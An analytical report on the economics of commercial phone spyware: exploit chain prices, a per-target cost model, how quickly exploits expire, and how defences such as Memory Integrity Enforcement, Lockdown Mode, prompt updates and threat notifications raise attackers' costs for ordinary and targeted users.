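Apple says the exploit chains in commercial spyware cost "millions of dollars to develop". It did not publish a calculation, and a high figure makes its defences look strong. The claim is still believable, given the specialist teams and years of work described earlier.

The cost of developing an exploit mostly determines the lowest price at which a team can stay in business. The actual price depends on how much the buyer wants access and what other ways they have to get it. Someone who finds a flaw quickly can sell it for far more than they spent finding it. A team may also recover none of its costs if its exploit chain stops working just before the sale.

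A company with many customers can also charge each of them less than an exploit cost to develop. In 2018, two years after the FBI paid $900,000 to open one phone, the US company Grayshift sold police a box that could unlock 300 iPhones for $15,000, or an unlimited number for $30,000. The exploits inside were probably expensive to develop, but Grayshift could spread that cost across many police forces.

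### What governments pay for finished spyware

Spyware vendors charge for a complete service, which includes exploits, the software that runs on the phone, servers and support. The clearest price list is one from NSO Group that leaked in 2016. Customers paid $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhone or Android users, so the smallest package cost $1.15 million. Another 20 targets cost $250,000, another 50 cost $500,000, and another 100 cost $800,000, which was less than the price of the initial package for ten.

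Actual contracts were often far larger. Mexico's attorney general's office signed one with NSO for $32 million in 2014, and the Mexican government later disclosed a total of $61 million across 31 contracts. In Ghana, a reseller bought Pegasus from NSO for $5.5 million and charged the national communications authority $8 million. Press reports based on anonymous sources put Saudi Arabia's 2017 installation fee at $55 million. *Confirmed Historical Prices* doesn't give the number of targets for any of these contracts, so we can't tell from them whether the customers paid the 2016 rates.

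Later proposals from other vendors limited how many phones a customer could monitor at once. Candiru asked for €16 million in a proposal that leaked in 2021. *Confirmed Historical Prices* describes the terms as similar to those of an offer for Intellexa's Predator spyware, which allowed unlimited infections but only ten monitored phones at once. It gives the same price for both offers, which may be a mix-up. Such terms don't limit the total number of victims, because the customer can stop monitoring one phone and move to the next.

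Another Predator package cost €8 million with 12 months of support, according to *0day industry awesome*, a public list of prices. Intellexa asked an extra €3 million for spyware that would survive a restart, and €1.2 million for permission to attack phones in five more countries. The fee for more countries was for a wider licence, and may not have required a new exploit.

### Has AI changed prices?

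No public price data from the second half of 2026 shows that AI has changed what phone exploits cost. In July a new company, IRIS C2, advertised payments of $10,000 to $7 million, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The maximum matches what Crowdfense had offered for an iPhone exploit chain since 2024, but a new company's advertisement is weak evidence of what buyers pay.

Contest prizes give mixed evidence on whether phone exploits are getting cheaper. The October 2026 prize for compromising an iPhone 17 or Pixel 10 was $300,000, up from $250,000 for a phone chain at a 2023 contest. But ForkLog wrote in spring 2026 that the Zero Day Initiative had offered up to $1 million for exceptional attacks, while the October rules had no phone or messaging prize above $300,000. A lower maximum could reflect cheaper exploits or a smaller prize budget.

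AI has clearly reduced the cost of some of the work. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to build a three-flaw exploit chain for Chrome on Windows in six days. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that having AI find one critical browser flaw cost $43 in July 2026 and $4 in September. Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws, and it tested the models on a flaw it already knew about. Both results concern browsers, and finding a flaw is only the first step towards a phone exploit chain.

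Even if AI makes flaws cheaper to find, a reliable phone exploit chain may not become cheaper to buy. d'Antoine argues that AI also helps makers and rival attackers find the same flaws, so buyers must assume that an exploit in a heavily searched product will not last long. They might pay less for each exploit but would need replacements more often. A chain in a part of the phone that AI searches poorly could become more valuable. She expects the market to swing between too many exploits and too few, but gives no prices.

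## What does it cost to attack one chosen person?

An attacker can use a $5 million exploit chain more than once, so the chain costs less than $5 million per victim. The number of uses depends on how soon the phone's maker fixes the flaws, and each use makes a fix slightly more likely. The per-target cost is the total expected cost of compromising one more chosen person, including a share of the cost of the chain. Intelligence services and vendors keep this figure secret, but a simple model shows what determines it. The model is illustrative, and its inputs are round numbers, not measurements.

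### A simple model

The model has five quantities:

- F is what the chain costs to build or buy.
- u is the number of people the attacker targets each year.
- p is the chance that a single use burns the chain.
- λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the yearly rate at which the attacker loses the chain for other reasons, for example because a researcher reports one of the flaws.
- c is the labour cost per target, such as preparing the attack and reading what comes back.

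Schneier (2014) notes in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that using a flaw can give it away, and that someone else can discover it even if it is never used. The model therefore needs both p and λ.

If the attacker targets u people a year, their use of the chain burns it at a rate of pu a year. Adding the other losses gives a total rate of λ + pu, so the chain lasts 1/(λ + pu) years on average and serves u/(λ + pu) targets. Dividing F by that number and adding the labour gives:

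Per-target cost = F(p + λ/u) + c

An attack pays when the target is worth more than this to the attacker.

Suppose the chain costs $5 million, each use has a 1% chance of burning it, and λ is 1, so an unused chain lasts a year on average. Ignoring labour for now, a service with 100 targets a year keeps the chain for six months on average and uses it on 50 people, at $100,000 each. A service with five targets a year keeps it for just over 11 months on average but uses it on fewer than five people, at $1.05 million each.

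| Targets per year | Average life of the chain | Targets per chain | Chain cost per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.4 months | 4.8 | $1,050,000 |
| 20 | 10 months | 16.7 | $300,000 |
| 100 | 6 months | 50 | $100,000 |
| 1,000 | 33 days | 91 | $55,000 |

As the service attacks more people, the chain cost per target falls steeply at first and then levels off. The loss from ageing, λF/u, is spread over more targets, but each use still adds an expected loss of pF, which is $50,000 here, so the chain cost per target can't fall below that.

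### Why scale favours large services and vendors

A service with 100 targets pays less than a tenth as much per person as a service with five, even if both buy the same exploit chain at the same price. A small service can spread the cost over more targets, but it may not have 100 people it wants to spy on.

Spyware vendors solve this problem by spreading the cost of a chain across many governments. If 20 governments with five targets each use one vendor's chain, the chain costs $100,000 per target for 100 targets a year. The vendor can add a large profit and still charge far less than the $1.05 million each government would pay alone. In return, the governments accept a chain that will last about half as long.

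Maintenance also costs less per target when a service has more targets. Ellis's hypothetical maintenance bill of $200,000 a month would add $24,000 per target for a service with 100 targets a year and $480,000 for a service with five.

Spare exploits are another shared cost. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, simulated the cost of having at least five working tools at all times. Most scenarios cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years. These figures are only a rough guide because the scenarios covered software of every kind and used Zerodium's advertised prices. If a stock like that served 100 targets a year, it would cost $250,000 to $750,000 per target.

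Once a service has decided to keep a chain in stock, it can afford to attack people who would not have justified buying one. Each extra target adds only pF + c to its yearly costs, which in the example is $50,000 plus labour, even for the small service whose average cost per target is $1.05 million.

NSO Group's leaked 2016 price list had a similar pattern. The first ten targets cost $65,000 each on top of the installation fee, while a package of 100 extra targets worked out to $8,000 each. If NSO was covering its costs on that package, its expected loss from each use must have been below $8,000. For a chain worth $1.5 million, the highest price a broker advertised that year, p would have to be about 0.5% or less. This is a loose inference, but it suggests that the example's 1% may be too high for a careful vendor.

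### Why attackers guarded their exploits

In the example, each use of the chain carries an average expected loss of $50,000, but the loss is much higher for targets who are more likely to catch the attack. If a security researcher has a 20% chance of catching it, the expected loss is $1 million. The attackers behind Operation Triangulation therefore had good reason to check twice whether a phone might belong to a researcher.

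Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the US National Security Agency (NSA) routinely made this calculation. Schneier's *How the NSA Thinks About Secrecy and Risk* describes FOXACID, a system of servers that attacked the computers of people the agency had lured to them. The server already had a record of who the visitor was and how valuable the agency expected their data to be. It might use a rare zero-day on a high-value target, but not on one technically skilled enough to notice. It used less valuable exploits on low-value targets, and might use one that was already public if the target was also technically skilled. Operators had written instructions to stop in some cases, such as when they found security software on the machine.

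An attacker also has to decide whether to use an exploit now or save it for something more important. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice with two probabilities. Stealth is the chance that an exploit will still be usable next year if its owner uses it now, and Persistence is the chance that it will still be usable if its owner does not. In the terms used here, a high p means low Stealth, and a high λ means low Persistence.

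In their example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. A payoff loses a tenth of its value for each year of waiting, and using the exploit halves its chance of surviving. If an unused exploit is certain to survive, the owner should wait for a 4 or higher. If it has only a 40% chance of surviving, close to the 37% that λ = 1 implies, the owner should use it at once whatever the stakes.

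The stakes in international politics are less even than the numbers on a die, because a few events matter far more than the rest. If the payoffs double from one face to the next, from 1 up to 32, then under their formula it is better to skip the two lowest faces even at 40%. So even if a chain is likely to expire within a year, a service may have reason to hold it back, but only from its least important targets.

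### Why ordinary users were long spared

Few people have $50,000 that a criminal could steal through their phone, and fewer still have secrets worth that much to a foreign government. In the model, an attacker who pays full price for an exploit chain and wants to keep it usable has no reason to use it on anyone outside these two groups.

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research had already made a similar argument about online crime in general. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), he set out to explain why so few internet users came to harm when so many neglected basic precautions. He distinguished scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. Phishing is scalable. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, sending 10 million emails costs an established attacker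 barely more than sending five million.

One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. At minimum wage, that money would pay for an hour of work on each of 386 people, so the spam campaign reached about 900,000 times as many people. In one experiment, 72% of people fell for phishing emails tailored to them, compared with 16% for generic ones. That makes tailored emails 4.5 times as effective, which is not enough to make up for reaching so few people.

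Herley concluded that targeted attackers must choose victims worth far more than the average. This works only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can see who they are. Wealth is concentrated enough to meet the first condition. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* reports that less than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Everyone else is a poor target for an attack that takes individual effort, however careless they are.

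Phone exploits have features of both kinds of attack. Copying the code costs nothing, so an attack looks scalable, but each use risks exposing the exploit chain, and that risk is a cost just as an hour of labour is. States can also identify valuable targets more easily than criminals can. A government knows which people are ministers or journalists, while a criminal with a list of phone numbers can't tell who has a lot of money in the bank.

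The $50,000 minimum assumes that the attacker targets phones one at a time and loses the chain as soon as someone detects it. An attacker who infected a million phones in a weekend, before the maker could issue a fix, would pay $5 per phone for the same chain. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) calculates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. By that formula, an attack on ordinary people is profitable if it reaches enough of them.

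Carlini and colleagues argue that such attacks stayed crude because of the labour involved. Attackers could study one victim closely or hit millions in the same way, but they couldn't afford to study millions closely. Criminals planning a mass attack on phones would also have needed millions of dollars upfront and a way to make money from the infected phones. Herley notes that thieves often need money mules, people who pass stolen funds through their own accounts, to profit from stolen bank logins. When mules are scarce, extra logins are worth little. Ordinary phishing could supply enough logins to keep the available mules busy, without criminals having to pay for a zero-day.

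### What changes when a chain is stolen

An attacker who gets an exploit chain for free has an F close to zero and pays only the labour cost c. In the example, the amount a target must be worth falls from $100,000 to the cost of delivering the attack and using what it collects. An attacker who automates most of that work can profit from attacking ordinary people.

Thieves also have less reason to be careful, because although they may want the chain to keep working, they have no investment to recover. Axelrod and Iliev use criminals who exploit stolen credit card data as an example of attackers whose stakes stay constant, and find that such attackers should use an exploit as soon as possible and for as long as they can. Thieves also have no secret to protect if the maker has already fixed the flaws, as Apple had with those in Coruna.

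At the average price Operation Zero paid Peter Williams for each component of stolen code, three components would cost about $486,000. If those three formed a working chain, the chain would cost just under $10,000 per target at 100 targets a year, a tenth of the figure in the main example.

When an exploit chain is stolen, its original owner bears much of the cost. If thieves used a still-secret chain to attack phones at a rate of 10,000 a year, and each attack had a 1% chance of exposing it, the chain would last less than four days on average. The owner who paid $5 million for it would then have to replace it.

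### How quickly do exploits expire?

The example's λ of 1 falls between two very different estimates. The longer one comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Andy Bogart at the research organisation RAND. They examined 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 belonging to a private research group, which they treated as a stand-in for a state. The underlying flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before they became public. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws.

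An average life of 6.9 years gives a λ of about 0.145, which would lower the cost per target for the service with five targets a year from $1.05 million to $195,000. But RAND's figures describe single flaws, and a chain can fail when any of its parts does. If a chain needs three flaws that expire independently, their rates add up to about 0.43 and the cost per target rises to $485,000.

Another reason to be cautious about applying the study to phones is that only 14 of the exploits were for Apple products of any kind. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also calls the dataset small and potentially idiosyncratic, and notes that RAND measured how often flaws became public, not how often rival services found them in secret. A rival's discovery matters to the first owner because the rival may get caught using the flaw.

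There was already evidence in 2017 that independent parties found the same flaws more often in Android. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and found that at least two independent parties had reported 12.7% of them. For Android in 2016 and 2017, the figure was 21.9%. These are not yearly rates, so they can't replace λ directly. They also describe flaws that people reported so they could be fixed, which may be easier to find than those an intelligence service keeps.

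Tierney and colleagues give much shorter lifetimes. In their data, which ended in August 2022, 20 phone flaws had a median usable life of 91 days and a mean of 132 days, which corresponds to a loss rate of about 2.8 a year. Most of their data came from lists of zero-days caught in use, so this rate probably includes losses from detection and is closer to λ + pu than to λ alone. At that total rate, a $5 million chain would cost about $138,000 per target for a service with 100 targets a year and about $2.8 million per target for a service with five.

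The two RAND studies' results differ partly because of how they measured. Tierney and colleagues counted from the last major software update before a flaw was discovered, although the flaw could be older, and their sources mostly left out exploits that nobody caught.

Part of the gap may be real. Phones in the later study received an update every 20 days on average, and each update could close a flaw or break an exploit. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, reports that separate teams increasingly find the same bugs, and concludes that governments can almost never be sure they alone have a capability. Exploit chains for modern phones therefore probably stop working much sooner than the 6.9-year figure suggests, but there is too little public evidence to say how much sooner.

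### What the model leaves out

A state may have non-financial reasons to spy on someone. For example, a government may spend more on spying on an exiled critic than any financial calculation could justify, because the ruler feels insulted. Intelligence services also work to a budget rather than for profit. In the example, $10 million a year pays for two chains and covers 100 targets, so a service with that budget would rank the people it wants to watch and stop at the hundredth. The average is $100,000 per target, but the hundredth person's phone need not be worth that much to anyone outside the service.

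Cheaper routes also limit what a chain is worth. If an agent can learn a target's unlock code for $20,000, a service should pay more for a remote attack only if it is safer, faster or harder to notice.

The model also assumes a chain is worthless once the maker fixes it, but some attackers keep using it as an n-day. DeSombre Bernsen found that China extends the life of its exploits this way, which spreads F over more targets.

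Outsiders rarely see any of the model's inputs, and p is especially hard to estimate. Researchers know about the attacks they catch, but to estimate p they would also need to know how many went unnoticed. The attacker knows how many people it has targeted, but when a flaw disappears in a routine update, it may not know whether one of its own attacks revealed it.

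## Who protects an ordinary user, and how much do the defences raise the cost?

The cost per target depends heavily on the phone's maker. Each update that fixes a flaw shortens the life of an exploit chain, and each new mitigation makes the next chain more expensive to build. Ordinary users can do neither, so the maker is mostly responsible for defending the phone. The owner's part is to choose a phone that still gets updates and install them.

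A phone maker can afford defences that no individual could, because it spreads the cost over all its customers. If a company spends $500 million on a new defence and a billion people eventually own phones that have it, the defence costs 50 cents per person. Spyware vendors also spread the cost of an exploit chain over many targets, but they have far fewer targets than a phone maker has customers.

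Much of this protection reaches ordinary users as a by-product. Apple says it aims its work on memory flaws mainly at the spyware industry, which attacks a small number of people because of who they are. A student's iPhone runs the same software as a journalist's, so the student gets the same defence.

### Where the maker's protection ends

Apple supports its phones for many years. As of November 2026, the iPhone 11 and later could run the newest software, iOS 27.2, and *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) notes that Apple had just released a security update for the iPhone XS and XR, which went on sale in 2018. Some Android makers stop issuing updates much sooner. Someone who buys a phone with three years of updates left and keeps it for six will spend the last three years exposed to flaws the maker will never fix.

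Owners who install updates late are exposed too. In autumn 2026 the security company Sekoia found that attackers were using compromised or cloned websites in the United States, Ukraine, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria for watering-hole attacks. For a week the attackers also controlled the code of a Ukrainian web analytics service, which put visitors to hundreds of legitimate sites at risk. Sekoia attributes the campaign, with moderate to high confidence, to a group widely linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

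According to Sekoia, the makers had already fixed every flaw the attackers used. The Android chain combined a Chrome flaw, which Google fixed in the desktop version in March 2026, with a Qualcomm driver flaw listed in Android's August 2025 security bulletin. A phone still vulnerable at the end of August 2026 therefore had a browser about five months out of date and system software about a year out of date.

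Old iPhones may have been vulnerable even with every available update. One of the chains targeted iOS 16.7, a version Apple keeps for phones that can't run anything newer, and it needed two flaws. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* checked three Apple security pages for that version, and one of the two flaws was missing from all of them. Apple may have fixed that flaw without listing it, or fixed it only on newer phones.

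Android fixes often pass through several companies. The chip maker repairs its driver, Google publishes the fix, and the phone's manufacturer and sometimes the mobile carrier decide when owners receive it. Chrome updates separately through the Play Store, so a phone that no longer gets updates from its maker can still have a current browser for a while. That may block the first step of a web attack.

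Updates cannot fix every flaw. *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips* (Mendes, 2026) describes one in the chips of the iPhone XS, XR and 11. The flaw is in the boot code, the first instructions a phone runs when it starts, which the factory writes permanently into the chip. An attacker normally needs the phone in hand to use this kind of flaw, so it matters more to someone whose phone the police might seize than to someone browsing at home.

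Employers can force people to update. Ars Technica reported in March 2026 that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had ordered federal agencies to patch three of the flaws that the Coruna kit used. Nobody can order an ordinary user to update, but Apple sent alerts that month urging owners of iPhones with older software to do so, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple products using Lockdown Mode have never been hacked, company confirms*. In June Apple also began releasing security fixes ahead of its major software releases, a change that MacDailyNews' *Apple accelerates security updates to counter AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) links to attackers' use of AI.

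There is some evidence that enforced updates help. Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, reports that iVerify found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans of consumers' phones and 0.7 per 1,000 scans of company phones. iVerify attributes the lower rate on company phones to enforced updates, detection software and network controls. But iVerify sells security to companies, and consumers who choose to scan their phones may have more reason than most to suspect an infection.

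### How Memory Integrity Enforcement works

Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. It combines changes to the chip and the operating system meant to stop attackers from turning memory flaws into working exploits.

When a program needs to store a picture or a message, the operating system gives it a block of memory. On a protected iPhone, each small block also gets a tag, which works like a secret number, and the program receives that tag with the block's address. Whenever the program reads or writes the block, the chip compares the program's tag with the block's. If they differ, the chip stops the access, the app crashes and the phone logs the event.

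Memory tagging stops two of the most common memory errors. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of its own block of memory and into the next one. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so the chip stops the write at the boundary. In a use-after-free error, a program keeps using a block after giving it back. The system changes the tag when it reuses the block, so the program's old tag no longer works.

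Checking tags slows a phone down, so Apple uses them only where faster methods fail. The operating system first sorts memory by purpose, which makes it hard for an attacker to put one kind of data where a program expects another. Tags then protect the small blocks that this sorting can't keep apart. An attacker who learned the tags could get around them, so Apple picks them unpredictably and designed the chip so that its timing does not reveal them. The chip also checks each access immediately. Apple rejected a mode that reports mismatches only afterwards, because the delay gives attackers time to act.

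Before memory tagging, attackers who lost one memory flaw could often replace it with another. Most such flaws let them read or change memory that should have been out of reach, so the rest of the exploit chain could stay as it was. An ordinary fix removes a single flaw, but tagging is meant to block the technique used to exploit it, so a replacement flaw of the same kind tends to fail at the same point.

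### What Apple's tests found

Apple's own attack team tested the design from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulation and finally on prototype hardware. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains that attackers had used against iPhones. It also tried more recent flaws, chosen because they seemed most likely to survive the new defence. Apple published results for six of these chains and said that its team could not get any of them working again, even by swapping in new flaws. The few memory errors that remained usable were too unreliable to build an exploit on.

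Apple says the protection misses some errors, including an overflow that stays inside a single block, where all the memory has the same tag, but calls these extremely rare. The protection covers the kernel and more than 70 other system processes, but developers of other apps have to turn it on themselves. Earlier iPhones lack the hardware and get only the software part. Someone who bought an iPhone 16 in the summer of 2025 and keeps it for five years won't have the full protection until 2030.

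The defence also does nothing against flaws that don't involve memory, or against someone who tricks the owner into giving up a password. Apple set and judged its own tests, though outsiders have since begun to test its defences. In May 2026 researchers demonstrated an exploit against Apple's M5 chip.

### How much more does an attack cost?

Apple expects exploit chains to become "significantly more expensive" to develop and maintain, but it has given no figure. The previous section's model can be used for a rough illustration, assuming the new defence doubled the price of the $5 million chain and halved the average life of an unused one to six months. The chain cost per target would then rise from $100,000 to $300,000 for a service with 100 targets a year, and from $1.05 million to $4.1 million for a service with five. The increase is larger for the small service because it has fewer targets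 over whom to spread the cost of a chain that expires sooner.

Market prices don't clearly show how large the real increase is. Apple doubled its top bounty a month after the launch, as one would expect if chains had become harder to build. But Crowdfense's highest offer for an iPhone zero-click chain was $7 million in both 2024 and April 2026. Brokers may be slow to change their advertised prices, or may still be buying chains that work only on older iPhones.

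A higher development cost does not deter a criminal who has stolen a finished exploit chain. A new iPhone still protects an ordinary user from such a criminal, because a chain written for older phones will probably fail on it.

### Who has memory tagging on Android?

Google's phones had memory-tagging hardware two years before Apple's. The Pixel 8 launched in October 2023 with support for the Memory Tagging Extension, designed by the chip company Arm. According to GrapheneOS, a project that makes a more secure version of Android, the extension was never on by default in Android or Google's own Pixel software. Android 16's optional Advanced Protection Mode uses tagging for a few processes.

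Owners of some phones can also turn on tagging in the developer menu. Android Developers' *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)*, part of Google's guidance for app makers, recommends against this for normal use because it may make the phone slower or less stable. Despite these risks, GrapheneOS uses tagging throughout the operating system, including the kernel, except in a few device-specific processes.

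| Phone | Memory tagging |
|---|---|
| iPhone 17 and iPhone Air | Always on for the kernel and over 70 system processes |
| Earlier iPhones | None, though they sort memory by purpose |
| Pixel 8 to Pixel 10 | Off by default; Advanced Protection Mode uses it for a few processes |
| Pixel 8 to Pixel 10 with GrapheneOS | On across almost the whole operating system |
| Pixel 11 | Disabled in the phone's built-in software |

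The Pixel 11 seems to be a step backwards. GrapheneOS at first believed that Google had left out memory tagging altogether, then found that the chip still had minimal support for it. Privacy Guides' *Pixel 11 Has Hardware MTE Support, "May Still Be Usable" for GrapheneOS* (2026) reports GrapheneOS's guess, as an outside developer, that Google removed most of the parts that made tagging fast in order to save money, then disabled it because it had become too slow.

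Apple criticises Android's version of tagging for being optional and poorly supported by the rest of the operating system. It also cites research in which attackers could work out the tags on Pixel phones from the chip's behaviour. Apple is a competitor, but GrapheneOS makes the same complaint about Google's defaults. PhoneArena reports that Apple itself uses tagging less aggressively than GrapheneOS and left out third-party apps because of concerns about stability. The default matters most for an ordinary user, because few people will install a different operating system or look through a menu meant for developers.

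### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, which Apple introduced in 2022, protects a phone by turning off features that attackers often use to get in. The underlying flaws are still there, but an attacker has fewer ways to reach them.

Lockdown Mode makes the phone less convenient to use. *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* (Adorno, 2026) lists the main restrictions. The phone blocks most types of message attachment and shows no link previews. Some websites don't work properly because Safari can't use certain web technologies. FaceTime calls get through only from people the owner has called in the past 30 days, and shared photos lose their location information. The phone must be unlocked before it will connect to a computer.

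That last restriction also matters to people whose phones the authorities seize. The FBI could not get into Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson's iPhone because it was in Lockdown Mode (Schneier, 2026, *iPhone Lockdown Mode Protects Washington Post Reporter*).

Some attackers avoid phones in Lockdown Mode. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) found that the exploit kit stopped if the phone was in Lockdown Mode or the owner was browsing privately. MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) mentions a similar finding by Google researchers about spyware that abandoned the infection, apparently to avoid leaving traces. Stopping would make economic sense, because a person who turns on Lockdown Mode is more likely than most to have a suspicious crash investigated, which raises the risk that the exploit will be discovered and patched.

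If caution is the reason, the protection depends partly on Lockdown Mode being rare. Attackers can skip a few wary people, but they would have to find another way in if millions of their targets used it. Criminals with a leaked kit could also remove the check for Lockdown Mode, because they have less reason to keep the exploits secret. Nobody has reported whether Coruna's exploits would then work. They might not, because Lockdown Mode turns off some browser features that web attacks rely on.

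Apple recommends Lockdown Mode only for the few people who might face a highly sophisticated attack, and Espósito (2026), in *iPhone Lockdown Mode*, tells readers they probably aren't among them. That advice is still reasonable for someone with an up-to-date phone. But after Coruna spread, Google recommended Lockdown Mode to anyone who couldn't update their iPhone, and those people are more likely to own an old phone than to be targeted by a state.

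### Has anyone broken into a phone in Lockdown Mode?

No public evidence shows that commercial spyware has ever infected a phone in Lockdown Mode. Apple said in March 2026 that it knew of no such case. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty International's Security Lab, said his team had seen no evidence of one either. According to MacRumors, Citizen Lab has confirmed that the mode blocked at least two attacks, one with Pegasus and one with Predator. These statements carry some weight because Amnesty and Citizen Lab look for infections and have often embarrassed Apple by finding them, but an infection could still have gone unnoticed.

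The first serious challenge came on 3 November 2026, when the security research team Calif posted a video of an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode. The attackers sent a malicious PDF to the phone over AirDrop, Apple's system for sharing files between nearby devices. They still had access after the phone updated to iOS 27.2. *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) names the German researcher Stefan Esser as a member of the team.

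If the video is genuine, the team did more than get around Lockdown Mode. Installing an update restarts the phone, which would remove spyware that runs only in working memory. The phone was also newer than the iPhone 17, so it presumably had Memory Integrity Enforcement.

But Calif had published no technical details by 8 November, and Apple had not responded. One Apple news site pointed out that AI makes such videos easy to fake and that the team might have broken into the phone before recording. It is also unclear whether the attack would work on a phone already running iOS 27.2. Calif had said earlier that it was reporting the flaws it found to Apple, which suggests Apple will be able to check the claim.

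A genuine video would prove that a skilled team could build an attack that works despite Lockdown Mode, and a well-funded intelligence service might be able to do the same. It would not show that the mode had failed against a zero-click attack, because someone had to accept the file. It also would not contradict Apple's March statement, which was about commercial spyware attacks on real victims.

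### Who warns the owner?

Since 2021 Apple has sent threat notifications to people it believes have been targeted with commercial spyware. *Apple sends fresh wave of mercenary spyware warnings worldwide* (Mendes, 2026) reports that Apple warned users in 110 countries in August 2026, bringing the total to more than 150 countries. Apple did not say how many people it warned.

Investigators thought the number was unusually large. In Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026), the researcher John Scott-Railton calls the scale and geographic diversity of the public posts "pretty unprecedented". Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Apple mass-alerts users to mercenary spyware* reports that iVerify and the digital rights group Access Now received a spike in requests for help. Apple had made the notifications more visible that month, so part of the spike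 may have come from people who would previously have missed the warning.

Apple sent another round of warnings at the end of October. *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026) takes its country count from a screenshot of the notification posted by the researcher Costin Raiu. TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026) attributes the figure of 110 to Apple, but 99 is better supported because Raiu had checked several recipients' notifications. The 110 may be left over from August.

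A notification means Apple thinks someone tried to attack the recipient, but the attack may have failed. Raiu said in early November that the phones' logs had so far shown no signs of compromise. Some people are targeted repeatedly. Ragıp Soylu, a journalist in Turkey, said the October warning was his third that year. Apple doesn't explain how it detects the attacks, because doing so could help spyware makers avoid detection.

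Apple's warnings seem to miss the attacks that ordinary users are now most likely to face. iVerify says Apple did not notify the owners of phones infected with Coruna or DarkSword, the two kits that accounted for about 75% of the infections iVerify detected. iVerify's data covers only the phones it scanned, and the company benefits if people believe that Apple's warnings are not enough. Apple may not have detected these infections, or it may have detected some but not counted them as the targeted attacks its notifications are for.

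### Why outside investigators see so little

People who receive a notification can ask specialists to examine their phone. Citizen Lab and Amnesty's Security Lab have confirmed many infections this way, mostly among journalists, activists and others governments want to watch. One confirmed case can lead to more, because investigators learn which traces to look for and which servers the attackers use. These small teams are unlikely to have time for everyone who loses cryptocurrency to a leaked exploit kit. The nearest substitute for an ordinary user is an automated check, such as iVerify's free one, which the company says has scanned hundreds of thousands of consumer devices.

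Even specialists see only part of what happens on an iPhone, because the sandbox restricts security software too. They mostly rely on backups, crash reports and other logs. In the Triangulation case, Kaspersky found signs of infection in backups of its employees' phones, but not the exploits. iVerify says criminals using leaked kits erased their traces before defenders could respond.

Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki have a good argument for giving security companies more visibility into the system, because an attacker who controls the kernel can see far more of the phone than the person trying to catch them. More people looking for infections would also make each attack more likely to expose the exploit. In the earlier example, raising that chance from 1% to 2% would add $50,000 to the cost of attacking each target.

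An attacker might misuse any access meant for defenders. An abusive partner could install a "security" app that reads everything on the phone, and police could make people install one. The software would also need powerful permissions, which would make it a tempting target. A more limited change would let owners export a fuller record of what their phone has been doing and give it to an investigator they trust. This would give no app new powers, but the record would contain private information.

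### What each measure does for different people

The same defence can help an ordinary user a lot and someone a state has singled out very little, or the other way round.

| Measure | For an ordinary user | For someone a state has singled out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt updates | Stop leaked kits that rely on n-days | Force the attacker to risk a zero-day |
| Memory Integrity Enforcement | Makes older chains fail, with nothing to set up | Makes a new chain more expensive, though some states will pay |
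| Lockdown Mode | Useful mainly when the phone can't get the latest updates | The strongest setting available against remote attacks on an iPhone |
| Threat notifications | Little help, if they miss criminals' use of leaked kits | Often the first sign of an attack |
| Forensic help | Usually limited to an automated check | Can confirm an infection and help identify the spyware |

Updates probably protect ordinary users most, because they block the leaked n-day chains that make attacking ordinary people profitable. A government that badly wants one person's messages may buy a zero-day instead, so its target also needs Lockdown Mode and a way to get help.

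Better defences against exploits also give intelligence services more reason to get someone's data in other ways. A service that can't afford a new iPhone exploit chain can still trick someone into linking their Signal account to its own device, which neither memory tagging nor a software update will stop.

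## How do tools built for states reach criminals?

By the end of 2025, criminals were using a state-grade exploit kit against anyone who opened one of their websites on an old enough iPhone. That September, when Apple announced Memory Integrity Enforcement, it wrote that "there has never been a successful, widespread malware attack against iPhone." In late November 2026, Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, warned that hackers were attacking iPhone users "on a massive scale", according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026).

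Apple's claim was debatable from the start. In 2019 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, reported that for at least two years, hacked websites had attacked every iPhone user who visited them. Apple replied that the attack was narrow and affected fewer than a dozen websites, all with content for the Uyghur community.

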